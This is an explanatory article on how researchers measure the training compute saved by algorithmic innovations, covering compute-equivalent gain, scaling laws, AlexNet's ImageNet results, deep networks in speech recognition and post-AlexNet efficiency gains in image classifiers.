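# How much training compute past architectural innovations in deep learning saved

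## How the efficiency gain from an innovation is measured

Algorithmic progress in deep learning is the fall over time in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Since 2012, researchers have changed nearly every part of training, including the layout of the neural network, the rule that adjusts its parameters, and how compute is divided between a larger network and more data. Over the same period, developers also used far more compute for each training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about five times per year. To measure what the better methods contributed, researchers have to separate it from the effect of this growth.

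Researchers usually state the gain from a better method as a multiple of compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that better training methods and data improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Figures for single innovations are much less settled, and two estimates for the same innovation can differ by a factor of ten or more. Part of the disagreement comes from poor data, and the rest comes from differences in what the multiple means and in the amount of compute at which researchers measure it.

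### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a language model two quantities largely fix the total: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of tokens D in the training text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The usual approximation is

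C ≈ 6ND

Training compute C, measured in FLOP, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Pearce and Song explain in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) that the factor of six covers a forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Training a network with 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP. If C is fixed, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of tokens the network can be trained on.

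Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a 10% probability would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted power laws that predict it from parameters, from data or from compute. Their exponent for parameters was about 0.076, so that doubling the number of parameters, with plenty of data available, multiplies the loss by about 0.95. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, gives the basic form, which in slightly different letters is

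L = E + A/Cᵅ

Here E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and α is the scaling exponent. Because of the power law, plotting the reducible loss (the loss minus E) against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α. The line is a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

Hoffmann and colleagues, in their 2022 work on the language model Chinchilla, split the reducible part in two:

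L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The middle term is the error from the network's finite size, and the last term is the error from finite data. Researchers infer E from fits rather than observing it directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) collected published fitted values for web text, which range from 1.68 to 2.01, and used 1.9 in their own experiments. They found that the choice had little effect on the exponents within a reasonable range.

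The small exponents are one reason the multiples in this literature look so large. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the compute. A method that lowers loss by a modest amount therefore saves a lot of compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for a slightly different purpose. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. The published results came in units that nobody could compare, for instance accuracy on a mathematics test and prediction error on a body of text, so they converted everything into training compute:

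1. Train a model with compute C without the technique, dividing C between parameters and data as well as possible, and record its performance.
2. Apply the technique at the same C and record the new performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old approach, again at its best, would need to reach the new performance.
4. The CEG is C′/C.

In one toy example, the enhanced model performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5.

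Other researchers then applied the measure to network design and training recipes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) defines it as the compute of a baseline model divided by the compute of an equally good but more efficient one. In every version, the gain is relative to an older method, called the reference algorithm.

A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Davidson and colleagues recognized that the gain might vary with scale, and reported it only at the scale of each original experiment. Gundlach and colleagues instead used a CEG function, f(C), defined so that a new method A′ with compute C/f(C) matches an old method A with compute C. The ordinary CEG, which they call a CEG multiplier, is the value f(C₀) at a chosen C₀. The gain is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f varies with C.

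Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, which gives the amount of compute the old method would have needed, according to *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Ho and colleagues estimated that physical compute had grown about a million-fold since 2014. Multiplying this by their estimated efficiency gain of 22,000 gives about a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. The result is reliable only if the efficiency gain holds at the scale in question, and Ho and colleagues point out that they never observe a gain as large as 22,000 in their data.

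### Two loss curves

Suppose that an old method's reducible loss falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.1, and that a new method has the same exponent but a reducible loss 20% lower at every budget. On logarithmic axes the two lines are parallel, so the efficiency gain is constant. At any budget, the old method needs (1/0.8)¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as much compute to match the new one.

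Now let the slopes differ. Give the old method an exponent of 0.08 and the new one an exponent of 0.10, and let the lines cross at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Setting the two reducible losses equal and solving for the ratio of the budgets gives

f(C) = (C/10¹⁵)^(1 − 0.08/0.10) = (C/10¹⁵)^0.2

so the gain grows tenfold each time compute grows 100,000-fold.

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Gain with parallel lines | Gain with a steeper new line | Compute the steeper method needs (FLOP) |
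|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 9.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 9.3 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10²⁰ | 9.3 | 10 | 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁵ | 9.3 | 100 | 10²³ |

According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one test at one scale would establish a gain known in advance to be scale-invariant, but a scale-dependent gain needs tests at many scales.

Below the crossing point, the steeper method performs worse than the old one, so a researcher with little compute could reasonably drop it. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small language models at two sizes. The innovations they classed as compute-dependent hurt performance at the smaller size and roughly matched the baseline at the larger one. This is consistent with a steeper line, but matching the baseline is weak evidence for large gains at larger scales.

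Davidson and colleagues also noted that the gain can be defined in two ways. Their CEG is the extra compute that the old method needs to match the new one, but the gain could equally be defined as the compute that the new method saves while matching the old one. The two definitions agree when the lines are parallel, but not when the slopes differ, as they do above. The new method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to match an old model trained with 10²⁰, a factor of 10. To match a new model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, the old method needs about 1.8 × 10²¹, a factor of 18. Both figures are correct, so readers can compare a reported gain with others only if they know its budget and direction.

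The same choice between a shift and a change in slope arises when researchers plot benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that better methods shift the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute. It acknowledges that better methods might change the line's slope, and leaves the direct test to future work.

### Where the estimates come from

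Controlled experiments come closest to the definition. In an ablation, researchers remove or revert one component of a method and measure what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small language model of 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and retuning the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). They recorded the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions reached. To measure slopes, they trained families of models with up to 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

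This approach takes little compute because the experiments are small, but that also makes its results less reliable for large models. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of these results, noted that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in a slope can greatly change the estimated gain. In the invented example, a new exponent of 0.105 instead of 0.10 would raise the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP from 100 to about 240. Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test on their own fits, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and varying the gap between two fitted exponents by 25% in either direction. Their estimate of the total gain at 2023 budgets, 3,360 in the central case, ranged from 485 to 35,860.

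A second concern is uneven tuning. The definition compares each method at its best, but researchers have spent years finding good settings for the methods now in use and have little reason to do the same for abandoned ones. A poorly tuned old method makes the new one look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues concede that exhaustive tuning at every scale might improve their older baseline.

When nobody has run the experiment, researchers use figures from published papers. Davidson and colleagues did this throughout, and often could give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a language model that can use a calculator and a search engine, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG on those tests exceeds 20. But models from different papers can also differ in training data and design, and the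 effects of those differences are then counted as part of the technique's gain.

**Statistical fits** use data on existing models. The simplest method picks a performance level and tracks the least compute anyone used to reach it each year, while a more elaborate one fits a formula to the whole record. Ho and colleagues collected about 231 language models with known size, training data, date and test performance. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the calendar year even when the real quantities don't change. The fitted growth rates implied that better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. To isolate the transformer's contribution, they added a constant that lowers the reducible loss of every transformer model, then converted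 that reduction into compute.

This approach covers the historical record, including improvements that nobody thought to list. But its estimate is a residual, so it also includes anything else that improved over the period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better training data. They also could not fully separate the effects of methods and compute, because methods improved as compute grew in their sample. They consider experiments better for measuring specific innovations.

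Another difficulty is the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at a given date, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developer-specific techniques can change the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Epoch AI also cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower than the fit by Ho and colleagues implies. Across the statistical estimates that Epoch AI gathered, the error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times per year. A fit that uses one multiplier for all compute budgets is also misspecified if the real gains depend on scale.

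**Calculation from known scaling laws** needs no new training runs and suits innovations that are rules for dividing a compute budget. The standard example is the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues for dividing compute between parameters and data, which revised earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues. The same formula gives the loss for the parameter count and data size that each rule prescribes, and the difference in loss converts directly into compute. Ho and colleagues calculated a saving of two to four times at the scale of the frontier models of the day. The arithmetic is exact, but the result is valid only if the formula holds at that scale and developers actually followed the old rule. Gundlach and colleagues note that for many historical models nobody knows which recipe the developers used.

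### Undefined gains, and costs outside the FLOP count

The gain is undefined when no amount of compute lets the old method match the new one. Suppose the old method levels off at a loss of 2.6 however much compute it receives, while the new one reaches 2.5. Then C′ does not exist at a loss of 2.5. At losses just above 2.6, the gain is defined but can be enormous. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that a high CEG may only mean that more compute does little for the task. When they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, they estimated a CEG of 1,200,000 for one combination of techniques on a set of hard mathematics problems. They thought some of the values from this method were implausibly high and suspected that the linear assumption was at fault.

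The gain is even harder to measure when an innovation gives a model a wholly new ability. For example, a language model can carry out a chemical synthesis only when it is connected to software that lets it run laboratory equipment. Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for many techniques of this kind. Even on ordinary tasks, the gain depends on the test. Toolformer's CEG ranged from 1 (no gain) on translation to more than 20 on some benchmarks.

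Several real costs do not show up in a count of training operations:

- **Wall-clock time.** FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the main steps in a transformer, saves time and energy but leaves the FLOP count as it was.
- **Stability.** Gundlach and colleagues found small FLOP savings from some changes to normalisation (the rescaling of numbers inside the network) and to learning-rate schedules, though these changes make training runs materially more reliable.
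- **Memory.** A mixture-of-experts model activates only a small part of its network for each token, which keeps FLOP low. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the hardware must still store the whole network and move data around it.
- **Inference cost**, the expense of running the model after training. Davidson and colleagues count this separately. In one of their cases the model writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. The CEG is above 26, and each answer costs about 200 times as much.

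Any of these may matter more than the FLOP saving to a developer short of memory or time, so a low CEG is poor evidence that an innovation was unimportant in practice.

### What could count as a step change

People who argue over whether deep learning advanced in leaps or in small increments often have different tests in mind.

One test compares a jump with the trend before it. The research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity as the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that is at 600 units and improving by two units a year, until a new development reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of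 at least ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* covers 37 technological trends and reports ten events that clearly exceeded 100 years and another five between ten and 100. AI Impacts looked for trends with suspected jumps, so these counts do not show how often jumps occur in technology generally.

The result depends heavily on the earlier trend, which a researcher has to choose. If efficiency had been doubling every year, a sudden tenfold gain would equal 3.3 years of progress, and a 1,024-fold gain would equal ten years. If efficiency had been improving by only 10% a year, the same tenfold gain would equal 24 years.

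Another test is how much of the total efficiency gain over a period came from one innovation. In the simplest account, efficiency gains multiply, so the natural way to divide the total is by logarithms. An innovation that improved efficiency 10-fold would then account for a third of a 1,000-fold total gain. This share is the same whether the gain arrived overnight or over a decade.

The remaining candidate is a change of slope, meaning a new scaling exponent, which can lead to a quite different verdict from the other two. In the invented example, the steeper method offers no gain at its crossing point, and if budgets then grow smoothly, so does the gain, without a discontinuity. By the time budgets reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is a factor of 100. If all other innovations together had contributed a factor of 10, the steeper method would account for two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic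 scale. Efficiency would seem to improve every year without any new invention if it were measured against the old method, but not if it were measured against the new one. The parallel shift of 9.3, by contrast, arrives all at once and changes no slope. If efficiency otherwise doubles every year, the shift amounts to a little over three years of progress, well short of what AI Impacts would call substantial.

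## The 2012 deep-learning turn in image and speech recognition

In 2012 a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest with far fewer errors than any rival. A deep network passes its input through several layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Over the same few years, deep networks began to replace an older statistical method in speech recognition. Many people treat 2012 as the clearest case of a sudden leap in AI, but this case is hard to measure because the researchers changed their method and greatly increased their computing power at the same time.

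### The ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011

In 2009, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, many people doubted that the learning algorithms of the time would benefit from so much data. To attract interest, Li started an annual contest in 2010 that used part of the collection.

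*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that gave teams about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, compared with about 20,000 images in 20 categories in an earlier contest, PASCAL VOC. Each team's program then labelled test photographs and could name several categories for each. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses.

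The 2010 winner, a team led by the electronics company NEC, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. Its program first used hand-designed formulas to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. One of these formulas, SIFT, records the directions of edges around points in the image. A support vector machine, a fairly simple learning algorithm, then used the numbers to tell the categories apart. The 2011 winner, from Xerox Research Centre Europe, kept this general approach but summarized the hand-designed features in more detail and reached 25.8%. Li later wrote that she had begun to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

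### AlexNet's two error rates

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner. They entered it as SuperVision, but it is now known as AlexNet. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and learns from the training photographs what the filters should detect. These learned filters replaced the hand-designed first stage.

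Published accounts give AlexNet's top-5 error as either 16.4% or 15.3%, and both figures are correct. Russakovsky and colleagues record 16.4% for the entry that used only the contest's own training photographs, and 15.3% for an entry that also used photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2% without extra data. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) compares 15.3% with 26.2% in its abstract, a gap of 10.9 percentage points. The gap is 9.8 points when neither entry uses extra data.

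Later sources give different figures for AlexNet's ImageNet error rate. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists 16.4%. AI Impacts used 16.4% in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* and 15.3% in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

The gap is too large for chance in the choice of test photographs to explain it. The 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rate are 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. Comparisons between years are less reliable because the organisers changed some of the categories in both 2011 and 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, whose labels the organisers had since released. AlexNet's error was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best hand-designed method. The abstract on the conference's website reports an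 error of 18.9% for AlexNet on the same test, which is still well below 25.7%.

### What was new in AlexNet

Convolutional networks were more than 20 years old by 2012. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten postcode digits in 1989, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his networks to process cheques. Understanding AI finds few differences in design between those networks and AlexNet. The main difference is size. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters.

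Faster hardware and more labelled data, which were not improvements in method, helped make this size possible. Graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia had developed for video games, carry out many calculations in parallel. With two of them, Krizhevsky and Sutskever could train hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. ImageNet supplied the labelled photographs, which would have been hugely expensive to collect in the 1990s.

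The changes to the training method were smaller, and Krizhevsky and colleagues give some idea of what each one did. The first was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Units in older networks passed their input through an S-shaped curve, such as tanh, which flattens out at both ends and slows learning. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. That is close to a compute-equivalent gain of six, but it was measured on one small network, at one error level, and on the training images rather than new ones.

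Dropout, by contrast, slowed training. During training it switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. This roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it AlexNet overfitted substantially, learning peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. The team also enlarged the training set by cropping and mirroring the photographs and altering their colours. Both methods let a large network learn from a limited number of labelled photographs, so compute alone is a poor measure of their value.

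### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and then improved it with methods developed since. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of digits. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989, while the rebuilt network took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The rebuilt network made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, or 4.1%, compared with the 5.0% reported in 1989. Karpathy could not reproduce the result exactly because the original images appear to be lost, so he substituted digits from a later collection.

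He then changed the training method step by step, keeping the size of the network about the same:

| Training method | Passes through the data | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 23 | 87 |
| Also a modern optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) | 23 | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Also dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

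Modern methods cut the errors by about 60%. Shifting the images helped most, while replacing tanh with ReLUs made little difference by itself. The ReLU result is consistent with the sixfold speed-up in AlexNet's tests because Karpathy measured the final error, while those tests measured how quickly training reached a given error level.

The improved version used about 3.5 times as much training compute as the original, because it made 80 passes over the data instead of 23. Karpathy also trained the 1989 version on a larger set of 50,000 images for 100 passes, and it still made 54 errors. That run processed about 8.6 times as many images as the improved version, which made 32 errors after training on the original amount of data. For a network of this size, the gain from modern methods therefore exceeds a factor of 8.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old method, which might have done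 better with a larger network and retuned settings.

Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. His experiment also includes methods from after 2012, such as the optimiser, so it doesn't measure AlexNet's contribution. It is still good evidence that more than hardware and data improved between 1989 and the present.

### Whether AlexNet was a discontinuity

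AI Impacts (2020) tested whether AlexNet broke with the earlier trend by measuring the discontinuity in years of progress. It used contestants' error rates from 2010 to 2012 and extended the trend from the first two contests in a straight line. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

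The error rate is unlikely to fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation and found a jump of four years using the logarithm of the error and six years using its reciprocal. All three results are below the ten years it requires for a substantial discontinuity.

AI Impacts acknowledges that two years of data leave the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". Two points always fit a straight line, so they don't show how much results normally vary from year to year. If the 2010 winner had had an error rate of 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the jump in the reciprocal would have been ten years. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the 2010 and 2011 contests, which could easily have moved the error rate by a percentage point.

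Other reasonable choices of data give quite different results. The first row of the table below is AI Impacts' own result, and the others come from applying the same arithmetic to the published error rates.

| Data used | Jump in years, raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of 2010 and 2011, AlexNet at 16.4% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Same trend, AlexNet at 15.3% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
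| 2010 test photographs only, AlexNet at 17.0% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Best hand-designed methods of 2010 and 2012, AlexNet at 16.4% | 9.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

The third row treats the hand-designed method with a 25.7% error as the state of the art in 2011. This avoids the changes in categories and supports AI Impacts. The last row measures progress in hand-designed methods over two years instead of one. The best hand-designed method in 2012 had a 26.2% error, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the trend is much flatter and AlexNet's lead equals more years of progress.

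The last row may be unreliable. A Xerox team took part in both years, and its error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, which suggests that the 2012 categories were harder. That would make progress in the older methods look slower than it was. Even so, the finding of no ten-year discontinuity depends on a single year's improvement, so it is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance. The evidence against a 100-year jump is stronger, since none of these calculations produces a jump close to that size.

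A longer record of error rates might help. AI Impacts notes that PASCAL VOC ran from 2005, but it had far fewer categories, and someone would have to work out how its scores correspond to ImageNet's. Even a good trend in error rates would not show how much compute AlexNet saved, because AlexNet and its rivals used different amounts.

### The same change in speech recognition

Most speech recognisers of the time used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of states, each standing for part of a sound. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the typical audio for each state as a combination of bell-shaped curves, scored how well a short slice of audio fitted each state. Researchers kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network.

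Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on recorded telephone calls from a benchmark called Switchboard. The share of words that the system got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, gathered this and other results from four research groups:

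| Task | Training audio (hours) | Deep network's error (%) | Older method, same audio (%) | Older method, more audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | | 16.0 |
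| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | |

The deep network did better on every task, but the improvement varied widely. It removed about a third of the errors on Switchboard and only 7% of those on broadcast news.

For Switchboard, the last column gives an older system trained on 2,000 hours of audio. A deep network trained on 309 hours matched it, so the gain was equivalent to about 6.5 times as much data. Hinton and colleagues describe the ratio as nearly seven, and Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in a later paper with the same title, call it six. The real gain on the first test set was probably larger, because the older system also adapted to each speaker and went over the recordings several times, while the deep network did neither.

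Yu and colleagues also report that the older system did better on one set of telephone calls, with an error of 25.2% against the deep network's 27.5%. On those calls, the deep network did not make up for the older system's combined advantages of more data, adaptation and repeated passes. A data-equivalent gain therefore depends on the test, much as a compute-equivalent gain does.

The Switchboard experiments also indicate where the improvement came from. A neural network with a single large layer between input and output had an error of 29.4% on the first test set, worse than the Gaussian mixture. Letting it use the neighbouring slices of audio reduced this to 25.7%. With seven layers and the same 45 million parameters, the error was 19.6%, so most of the gain came from depth rather than a larger network. Two later refinements reduced the error to 18.5%.

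Training the layers one at a time before training the whole network, a technique that had attracted much attention, contributed less than one point on this task. It mattered more for helping researchers get deep networks working in the first place, after which they found that they could often train them without it.

Researchers disagreed about how the advance ranked historically. Seide (2013) wrote in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that errors on Switchboard had by then fallen by over 40%, arguably the largest reduction from any single technology. Hinton and colleagues considered the largest single advance to be a method for training hidden Markov models introduced nearly four decades earlier.

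### Why the gain is hard to state in compute

These results are reported as error rates, hours of audio and years of progress. Hinton and colleagues do not give a compute-equivalent gain over the older speech systems, and AI Impacts does not give one for AlexNet. Working one out afterwards is difficult for several reasons.

The older methods may have levelled off. If no amount of compute would have brought a hand-designed image classifier down to a 16.4% error, the compute gain is undefined. The best such classifier made no visible progress between 2011 and 2012, and in Google's voice task the older system made more errors than the deep network despite having more training audio. But neither result proves that the older methods had reached a limit, and on Switchboard the older method came within 0.1 points of the deep network once it had more data and speaker adaptation.

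Theory doesn't settle the matter for speech either. Hinton and colleagues point out that a Gaussian mixture with enough components can represent a probability distribution to any required accuracy, which suggests that there is no ceiling in principle. But it can be very inefficient. For example, a suitable model can describe points close to the surface of a sphere with only a few parameters, while a mixture needs a great many components. The researchers expected speech to have a similarly simple underlying structure, because a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things. The older method might therefore have kept improving, but only with rapidly increasing compute.

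The two methods also used compute differently. A rough estimate for Switchboard might multiply parameters by hours of audio, following the approximation C ≈ 6ND. The older system had 102 million parameters and was trained on 2,000 hours, while the deep network had 45 million parameters and was trained on 309 hours, so the older system's product is about 15 times larger.

That figure would be a compute-equivalent gain only if both systems did the same amount of arithmetic per parameter per hour of audio, which is unlikely. When recognising speech, a deep network uses nearly all its parameters for every slice of audio, while a mixture-based system can skip most of its calculations. If the same was true in training, the mixture-based system might have needed less compute than the deep network even with 6.5 times the data, in which case the gain would be below one.

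Processing time can't replace a count of operations, because it also depends on the hardware. Hinton and colleagues explain that researchers could spread the training of large mixture models over many computers but found this difficult with deep networks. Deep networks depended instead on GPUs, which the older method had not needed and which sped up the networks' training by a factor of between 10 and 100.

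A further problem in AlexNet's case is that the number of photographs was fixed, so contestants who kept to the official data could use extra compute only for a larger model or longer training. Dropout and the altered copies were ways of getting more out of scarce labelled photographs.

Finally, a gain measured in 2012 might not hold at other scales. Neural networks with one intermediate layer had offered too little benefit to replace Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition two decades earlier, and LeCun's networks had done badly on larger, more complex images. Deep networks pulled ahead once researchers had enough data and compute. This is consistent with their error falling faster with scale than that of the older methods, but the evidence comes from different decades and can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent. AlexNet's error became a benchmark for later measurements. Researchers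 trained newer networks to the same error and counted the operations, which showed a 44-fold gain over the following years.

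## Image classifiers after AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold across networks published between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months on average, though some networks contributed much more to the reduction than others. A later statistical study of image classifiers estimated a halving time of nine months.

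### Training the published networks again

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI mostly used open-source versions of about 15 well-known networks, with their default settings. They trained each one on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs until it matched an AlexNet they had trained themselves. Their AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, compared with about 83% in the original paper. Part of the gap is probably because they tested each network on only one central crop of each photograph.

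They calculated the compute as the operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of epochs (passes through the training photographs). These networks each held the record for a time:

| Network | Year | Epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
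| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 | 1.8 |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but far fewer epochs. ShuffleNet saved compute mainly by needing few operations per image. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet accounted for almost 40% of the total gain. No network in the sample beat GoogLeNet for about three years, until two networks from 2017 raised the gain from 4.3 to 21. That fivefold increase equals about three years of progress at the average rate, so it roughly made up for the standstill.

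Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold saving to several changes, including sparser connections, batch normalisation, automated searches for better designs, and networks better sized for the target. They ran only a few ablations and did not divide the saving among these changes. They cite separate figures for three of them. Batch normalisation had given a 14-fold saving in an earlier test at a higher accuracy, GoogLeNet's sparse design came with a 4.3-fold gain, and shrinking a larger network to suit the target gave a 2.1-fold gain. Multiplied together, these figures give about 126, nearly three times the measured total.

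The 44-fold gain depends on some choices that look minor. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped training there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. At first, many of the newer networks passed the target accuracy at exactly epoch 31, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced these sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Some of the 44-fold gain therefore comes from the schedule rather than the design of the networks.

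Other choices probably made the gain look smaller. Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the newer networks to reach this target quickly, and they believed their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original. But they counted only the final training run, which leaves out the compute developers spent searching for designs such as EfficientNet's.

Hernandez and Brown also tried to estimate the growth in effective compute for the largest AI experiments. They multiplied the 25-fold gain through 2018 by a 300,000-fold increase in training compute to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They call this calculation speculative. It applies a gain from small image classifiers to much larger training runs.

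### Residual networks and the AlexNet-level target

The design that won the ImageNet contest in 2015 never set a record in these tests. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) wanted to train much deeper networks but found that adding layers past a certain depth made an ordinary network worse. Its error rose even on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, a deeper network could always match a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

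A residual network, or ResNet, makes it easier to find. If a group of layers should turn an input x into H(x), a ResNet trains the layers to compute only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and then adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If the best choice is to leave x unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. The shortcut that carries x past the layers adds no parameters and almost no compute, so He and colleagues could compare networks that differed only in whether they had shortcuts. The table gives the share of photographs for which each network's top prediction was wrong.

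| Layers | Error without shortcuts (%) | Error with shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

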